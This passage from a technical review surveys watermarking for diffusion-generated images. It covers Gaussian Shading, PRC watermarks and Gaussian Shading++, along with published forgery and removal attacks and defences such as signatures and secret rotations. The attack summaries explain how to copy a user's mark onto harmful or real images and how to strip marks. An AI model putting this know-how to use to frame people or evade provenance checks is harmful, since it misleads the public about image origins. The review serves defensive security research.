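On the same prompts, the FID was 69.9 for fixed-key Gaussian Shading, 63.7 for the PRC watermark and 63.5 for unmarked images. The classifier that had learned to detect every other watermark tested did no better than guessing on the PRC watermark, scoring 50% on new images.

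However, the parity checks make the mark more fragile, because a check fails if one of its three signs is wrong. With 14% of the signs wrong, about 67% of the checks still hold, which is easy to distinguish from half. With 34% wrong, the average that Chen and colleagues measured on damaged images, only about 51.5% hold. The actual detector does better than a simple count because it gives more weight to values far from zero, whose signs are more reliable. Gaussian Shading's majority vote tolerates that many errors much better, since each copy adds a little evidence.

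Checks with more positions are harder for an attacker to find, but they fail more often on damaged images. Gunn and colleagues acknowledged that three positions are too few for strong security. An attacker who tries checks one by one needs on the order of $n^{t-1}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of latent entries and $t$ the number of positions in a check. With $n = 2^{14}$ and $t = 3$, this is about $2^{28}$, or 270 million, if obtaining an image counts as one step. Gunn and colleagues suggested $t = 7$ for proper undetectability, but for that setting they reported only that the detector works on undamaged images. They advised against using their scheme where undetectability is critical, such as in steganography.

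Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, examined how secure these codes are in practical settings. Cryptography usually aims for 128 bits of security, meaning the best attack takes about $2^{128}$ operations. They estimated that the image watermark has less than 46 bits of security against an attack that recovers part of the secret key. A second attack exploits weak keys that the published key generation sometimes produces, and they proposed a revised procedure that makes such keys much rarer. A third removes the mark by adding carefully chosen errors until decoding fails, and reduces the scheme's security to below 60 bits.

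The 46-bit figure applies to a public-key version of the code, in which anyone can embed a mark but only the holder of the secret key can detect it. The attack starts from the public key, so it doesn't directly apply to Gunn and colleagues' scheme, where the provider keeps everything secret. However, Gunn and colleagues' own search of about $2^{28}$ steps shows that the setting with three positions is weak.

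None of this makes the images worse, and a user won't notice a regularity that takes hundreds of millions of steps to find. The weakness matters if someone is determined to find out which images carry the watermark. Wang and colleagues think PRC watermarks for images may still be practical.

### Gaussian Shading++

Yang and colleagues accepted the criticism about keys and in 2025 proposed a successor, Gaussian Shading++, that combines the two approaches. For each image, the provider draws a random 32-bit seed and uses a PRC to write it into the signs of the first two of the latent's four channels, or layers. It then hashes the seed with a secret key to make a keystream, encrypts a 256-bit payload with it, and writes the result into the other two channels as in the original scheme. The detector recovers the seed, then rebuilds the keystream and reads the payload. It no longer has to look up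 a nonce, but only half the latent is left for the payload, so each bit has 32 copies instead of 64.

The detector also counts votes differently. Instead of giving every sign one vote, it uses soft decoding, which weights each vote by how reliable the sign is. It treats the inversion error as Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{3/2}$ and calculates the expected sign of the original value from the recovered value $z$:

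$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign} \mid z] = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}}\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1 as its input goes from large negative to large positive values. A recovered value of 2 gets a weight of 0.70 and a value of 0.1 gets 0.04, so the first counts about 17 times as much. The detector decrypts these weighted votes and adds them up for each payload bit. Weighting the votes raised bit accuracy on blurred images from 94.8% to 97.2%, but changed it by less than one percentage point for most other kinds of damage.

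Yang and colleagues proved that the new scheme is undetectable with a fixed key. They replace the parts of the sign pattern with truly random bits one at a time and argue that an attacker can't notice any of the replacements. The proof assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function and that the PRC is secure. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) accordingly list Gaussian Shading++ and the PRC watermark as undetectable over many images, and the original Gaussian Shading as undetectable over only one image. This ranking applies when a provider reuses nonces, since Thietke and colleagues proved that the original is also undetectable over many images when every nonce is new.

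The experiments also fall short of the theory because they use 32-bit seeds. There are only about 4.3 billion such seeds, so by the birthday problem a provider has an even chance of repeating one after roughly 77,000 images. Two images with the same seed share a keystream, and if they come from the same user, the signs in half of their latents are identical. Such pairs are too rare to reduce variety noticeably, but the formal guarantee requires a longer seed, which is harder to recover from a damaged image.

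Recovering the seed is already the weak point. If the detector recovers the wrong seed, it builds the wrong keystream and the payload decrypts to random bits. In Yang and colleagues' comparison at the usual guidance scale of 7.5, with a false positive rate of one in a million, the original scheme with a fixed key detected every blurred image, while Gaussian Shading++ detected 97.4% and the PRC watermark 84.6%.

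Higher guidance scales make inversion less accurate, which widens the gap. Yang and colleagues generated images at several scales and inverted them all at a scale of 3. The table shows the share of damaged images in which the watermark was detected, at a false positive rate of one in a million. The JPEG compression, at quality 70, is much milder than in the 2024 tests.

| Guidance scale | JPEG: PRC | JPEG: GS++ | Blur: PRC | Blur: GS++ | Noise: PRC | Noise: GS++ |
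|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 9 | 0.898 | 0.966 | 0.784 | 0.938 | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| 15 | 0.746 | 0.838 | 0.434 | 0.782 | 0.434 | 0.536 |

Both methods still detected over 99% of unedited images at every guidance scale. When images generated at a high scale were also damaged, the detection rate of Gaussian Shading++ fell less than that of the PRC watermark, but it still missed nearly half of the noisy images at a scale of 15. The original scheme is more robust for a provider that is able to search its nonces.

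## 2024 to 2026: removing and forging the mark

An attacker who has the provider's model can try to defeat the detector by inverting a marked image to recover its starting noise, flipping the signs of some entries and generating the image again. When Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024, the mark survived until about 40% of the entries had been flipped. Random flips at that rate leave a correlation of only 0.2 between the old noise and the new, so the new image probably looks rather different from the original.

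Gaussian Shading treated forgery as a greater concern than removal. It acknowledged that anyone with the model could frame an honest user, and it relied on the provider to keep the model secret.

### One marked image and a public model

In December 2024 Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues showed in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* that this secrecy gives little protection. Their attacker needs a single marked image, such as one another user has posted online, and any public diffusion model as a proxy. The attack works because inverting the image with a different model from the one that made it still recovers much of the sign pattern.

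The attacker can use the recovered noise to alter an existing picture slightly, until it inverts to roughly the same noise as the marked image. This can make a real news photograph appear to be AI-generated. The attacker can also generate a new picture from the recovered noise with any prompt, including a harmful one. In both cases, the provider's detector attributes the picture to the user who made the marked image.

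In their main tests, Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy to attack four other models. Two were the larger SDXL and their own version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they had retrained on anime pictures. The other two were PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1, which other developers trained from scratch with a different type of network. The detector's threshold allowed one false positive in a million with 100,000 registered users. The table gives the share of forgeries that the detector accepted as genuine.

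| Target model | Existing picture, strongest setting | New picture, one attempt | New picture, any of nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.983 | 1.00 |
| SDXL | 1.00 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.96 | 0.934 | 1.00 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.95 | 0.656 | 0.88 |

The last column slightly overstates the attacker's success, since someone without access to the detector can't tell which of the nine pictures will pass. But a 66% success rate on the hardest target, with one attempt, already makes the detector's result doubtful evidence against a user.

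New pictures are also quick to forge. Each took between 30 seconds and two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, while altering an existing picture took 25 to 40 minutes. Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026) repeated the faster attack in *Forging Tree-Ring*, using free cloud hardware and taking about five and a half minutes per image. The detector accepted five of their six forgeries. They attacked only Tree-Ring, and with a single key, so this is evidence about how much computation the method needs more than about Gaussian Shading.

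Altering an existing picture leaves visible traces. At the strongest setting, PSNR, which measures how closely the pixels match the original, was only about 20 decibels, and LPIPS was about 0.25. Much of the change comes from slight shifts in edges, which lower PSNR sharply. Small faces and lettering degrade most, although an attacker can leave chosen regions unaltered. Weaker settings look better but work less often. On FLUX.1, the lightest setting in the main results fooled the detector 26% of the time.

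The same approach removes marks if the attacker pushes the recovered noise towards its opposite. This reduced detection to zero on all four models. LPIPS between the original and attacked images was then between 0.15 and 0.24, so removal also lowers image quality.

At the strongest setting on the retrained model, only 2% of the payload bits still matched. An unmarked image would match about half, so a 2% match is as unlikely by chance as a 98% match. A detector that also looked for too few matches would catch this image, but it wouldn't catch one from an attacker who stopped near 50%.

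Older removal methods did much worse against Gaussian Shading. One of them adds noise to the picture and has a diffusion model clean it up. After this treatment, the detector still found the mark in at least 97% of the images from three of the models and in 64% of those from FLUX.1. Yang and colleagues report that passing images through autoencoders (networks that compress a picture and rebuild it) defeats the successor scheme, Gaussian Shading++, and the PRC watermark, but not the original Gaussian Shading. The failure in Gaussian Shading++ again comes from its fragile seed.

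### Why the wrong model can read the mark

The attacker writes a sign pattern into the proxy model's latent, while the provider's detector uses its own latent. If the two models' encoders turn a picture into similar arrays, the pattern will show up in the same places in the detector's latent.

Müller and colleagues tested this with seven models, using each as both proxy and target, and compared the encoders on 100 photographs. Several models that look independent share parts. Common Canvas was trained from scratch on public-domain data, yet its autoencoder has the same weights as Stable Diffusion 2.1's, to three decimal places. SDXL and PixArt-Σ also have similar autoencoders. Attacks transferred better between models whose encoders behaved alike.

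Retraining the diffusion network doesn't protect a provider much either. Forgery became less accurate with more retraining, but its accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 steps, still above the detection threshold.

Similar autoencoders can't be the whole explanation. Mitsua Diffusion One's autoencoder is unlike Common Canvas's, yet marks passed easily between the two models. Most forgeries also worked with FLUX.1, which has 16 latent channels where Stable Diffusion has four. The starting noise shapes a picture's layout, so perhaps any good diffusion model can recover part of the noise from the layout, but none of these studies tested that directly.

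### What fresh keys do and don't prevent

An older attack averages thousands of marked images. The scenes blur together, leaving the pattern the images have in common, which the attacker can add to other pictures to forge the mark or subtract from marked ones to remove it. The attack requires every image to carry the same pattern. With 5,000 images, it forged Tree-Ring's mark in at least 90% of cases on all four models.

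The averaging attack failed to forge or remove the Gaussian Shading watermark when each image had a new key and nonce. Müller and colleagues point out that earlier reports of its success came from tests that reused the key and nonce. The same is true of reported successes for an attack that trains a classifier to recognise marked images and then alters an image until the classifier no longer recognises it as marked.

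Fresh keys don't stop someone who copies the noise of one image. The copy contains the provider's encrypted signs, so the forger doesn't need to decrypt anything. The provider has the matching nonce on file, so the detector decrypts the forgery correctly and finds the victim's payload. In cryptography this is called a replay attack. The proof of lossless performance doesn't cover it, because that proof is about whether an outsider can recognise a marked image, and here the outsider already knows that the image is marked.

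If the provider raised the threshold enough to reject forgeries, it would also reject many genuine images that had been edited. Müller and colleagues compared forgeries with genuine images altered by compression, added noise, slight rotation and other ordinary edits. The two groups overlapped in how well they matched the watermark, and some forgeries matched as well as undamaged originals.

They made this comparison for the retrained Stable Diffusion and for PixArt-Σ, and it may not hold as well for more distant models. Forgeries against FLUX.1 matched 74 to 81% of the payload bits on average, depending on the attack, while undamaged originals matched nearly all of them. The FLUX.1 latent had room for 256 copies of each bit, so edited originals may well keep a high match too. A provider with an unusual model could probably reject many forgeries this way, until a closer proxy became public.

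### Many pictures, one noise

*Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs even less: one marked image and an autoencoder, but no diffusion model.

Jain and colleagues start from the fact that one starting noise can produce many pictures, depending on the prompt. The detector doesn't have the prompt, so it has to map all of those pictures back to roughly the same noise. It must therefore detect the same mark across a whole region of clean latents. To check this, they took 1,000 images with one mark and 1,000 without, and found that a flat boundary in the latent space separated the two sets perfectly. A forger only has to move a picture into the region, and can find the region from the latent of a single marked image.

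The detector accepted 97% of their Gaussian Shading forgeries on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and all of them on 2.0. The changes were also harder to see, with a PSNR of about 33 decibels at the lightest setting. Removal was much less reliable, succeeding for 11 to 70% of images on version 1.4 and 12 to 59% on version 2.0, depending on how much distortion the attacker accepted.

Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the mark. Gaussian Shading fills the entire starting noise with its message, so it is easy to copy part of the message and hard to erase all of it. The threshold also makes forgery easier than removal, since a forger needs about 65% of the payload bits to match, while a remover has to spoil more than a third of them. Each bit is repeated 64 times, which makes the mark robust to damage but also allows an imperfect copy to pass.

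These results cover a narrow case. Jain and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 with the autoencoder from version 1.4, and Müller and colleagues had found that the autoencoders of versions 1.5 and 2.1 behave almost identically. For the forgeries, Jain and colleagues also chose marked images made from simple prompts, in which the mark is stronger. No one has yet tested whether an autoencoder alone is enough against a model like FLUX.1.

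### Removal and the hidden rotation

Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* that making a mark undetectable does not make it hard to remove. An attacker who inverts a marked image can see which noise values lie close to zero, and a small change can flip their signs. In the 16,384-entry latent, a change of length 2 aimed at the values closest to zero flipped 4.9% of the signs, while random noise of the same length flipped 0.5%.

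They tested the attack on the PRC watermark. At the largest change they tried, it removed the mark from 43% of images when the attacker inverted with an empty prompt, against 14% for random noise. They say that the attack can be adapted to Gaussian Shading but report no results for it. In theory, the attacker would gain less there. Flipping the 40% of signs whose values are closest to zero would take less than a third of the change needed to flip 40% at random. But inversion often misreads those signs anyway, so flipping them weakens the majority vote less.

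Their defence is to multiply the starting noise by a secret random rotation before generating the image, and to undo the rotation before detection. Rotated Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so image quality doesn't drop. The attacker sees the rotated values and can't tell from them which of the original values lie near zero. In tests, the targeted attack did no better than random noise. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 the rotation added about 1.1 seconds per image, or 8.5%, and the matrix took up about a gigabyte. The time and memory needed grow with the square of the latent's size, which is a problem for SDXL and a bigger one for video.

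Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that no efficient attacker can beat random noise of the same size. It assumes that:

- the mark is undetectable even to someone who has seen many marked images, which for Gaussian Shading requires a new nonce each time;
- every latent close enough to a marked one also counts as marked;
- the attacker can collect marked images but can't query the detector.

They state the result for changes of any size, which is too strong. If an attacker negates the entire noise array, the rotated array is negated too, so every hidden sign flips, whereas a random change of the same size would flip only about 35% of them. The proof overlooks changes whose direction depends on the image's own noise. This makes little difference for small changes, but Müller and colleagues' removal attack pushes the noise toward its negative, and the rotation gives no obvious protection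 against it.

The third assumption is also hard to meet, because a public checking service would let attackers test their edits. Lee and colleagues suspect that attackers could learn about the rotation from enough answers about slightly altered images. Lee and Chang's 2026 scheme addresses removal by attackers who can query the detector in batches.

### Signatures

To let outsiders check images, the provider has to publish the means of inverting them, which also gives forgers an accurate way to invert images. Gaussian Shading++ has an optional digital signature for this case. Yang and colleagues split the 256-bit payload into 32 bits that identify the user and 224 bits of signature, which only the provider's private key can produce. Anyone can verify the signature with a public key. A public detector also lets anyone tell marked images from unmarked ones, so the proof of lossless performance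 no longer applies.

A signature stops a forger from inventing a payload for a user who has never made an image. An exact copy of a mark includes its valid signature, so the signature only stops copies that contain errors. Ordinary detection tolerates 89 wrong bits, but a single wrong bit invalidates a signature. If each bit had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 256 would be right in only 8% of images.

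In tests on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the signature cut the success rate of newly generated forgeries from 89% to 48% when the proxy was version 1.4, and from 89% to 36% when it was version 1.5. When the proxy was version 2.1 itself, the rate fell only from 94% to 84%. These rates are for single attempts, and repeated attempts raised all of them. With SDXL as the proxy, no forgeries succeeded even without a signature, which is surprising because Müller and colleagues' attack worked well in the other direction. The likely reason is that the seed in Gaussian Shading++ must also survive the copying.

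This strictness makes genuine images harder to trace once they have been edited. The share that Yang and colleagues could trace to the right user fell from 98% to 16% for blurred images and from 97% to 72% for images with mild JPEG compression. It stayed at 99% for unedited images.

The signature is also short, at 224 bits. It uses ECDSA, a standard scheme whose signatures consist of two numbers, each about as long as the underlying key. Each number therefore has 112 bits, and the best general attack on a key of that length takes around $2^{56}$ steps, far below the usual target of $2^{128}$. A longer signature would be more secure but would leave room for fewer copies of each bit.

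### Tying the mark to the picture

A copied mark is valid on any picture because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Jain and colleagues suggest putting information about the content into the message, so that the provider can check whether the message matches the picture. SemBind, as Tamim and colleagues describe it, uses a trained network to adjust the mark in the noise according to the meaning of the image, so noise copied from one picture fails verification on unrelated content. This counters the attack in which a forger reuses an innocent user's noise with a harmful prompt. A forger who keeps the subject and changes one damaging detail would be harder to stop, because the meaning of the picture may barely change.

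A simpler option for a provider that uses a new nonce for every image is to store a thumbnail with each nonce. Each nonce should belong to only one image, so the provider could notice if it appeared in a different one. But many users would dislike having the provider store something about every image they make.

### Telling a copy from an original

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, argue that a forger with the wrong model can never copy the noise exactly. They treat the proxy model as a lossy channel and derive a lower bound on the error in the copy:

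$$D_{\min}(R) \ge D_{\mathrm{irr}} + \sigma^2\, 2^{-2(R - I_{\mathrm{pen}})}$$

Here $R$ is how much information the forger extracts, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$ measures the mismatch between the two models, and $I_{\mathrm{pen}}$ is the information lost to that mismatch. As $R$ grows, the second term vanishes and the first remains. The formula adds an information measure to a squared error, so it's better to read it as a description of the trade-off than as a way to calculate the error.

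A minimum error doesn't prevent forgery, because Gaussian Shading accepts poor copies of the noise. For FLUX.1, recovering the noise with the provider's own model gave a mean squared error of 0.40, and using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy gave 1.55. Unrelated noise would give 2. In the same study, the detector still accepted 88% of forgeries made by altering existing pictures to carry FLUX.1's mark.

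The error does offer a way to recognise copies. The majority vote hides copying errors, which is why forgeries and originals can have the same bit accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore skip the vote and compare all the recovered noise values with the noise from which the provider generated the original image. One of their two measures is the angle between the two arrays.

Lee and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original scores better than a randomly chosen forgery. For Gaussian Shading, the angle gave an AUC of at least 0.998 whenever the proxy differed from the target. When the two were the same model, the AUC fell to 0.975 for newly generated forgeries on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and to 0.933 on Stable Diffusion 3. This is the normal case for a provider that runs an open model, though the researchers consider it less realistic.

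The check requires the exact starting noise of the original image, so the provider has to store the noise or be able to regenerate it. Heavy noise and some other kinds of damage also make genuine images look more like copies. The forgers in these tests were trying to fool the watermark detector, not this check, so the results don't establish how well it would resist an attack designed to pass it. An AUC near 1 also doesn't establish how many forgeries the check would catch at a false alarm rate of one in a million.
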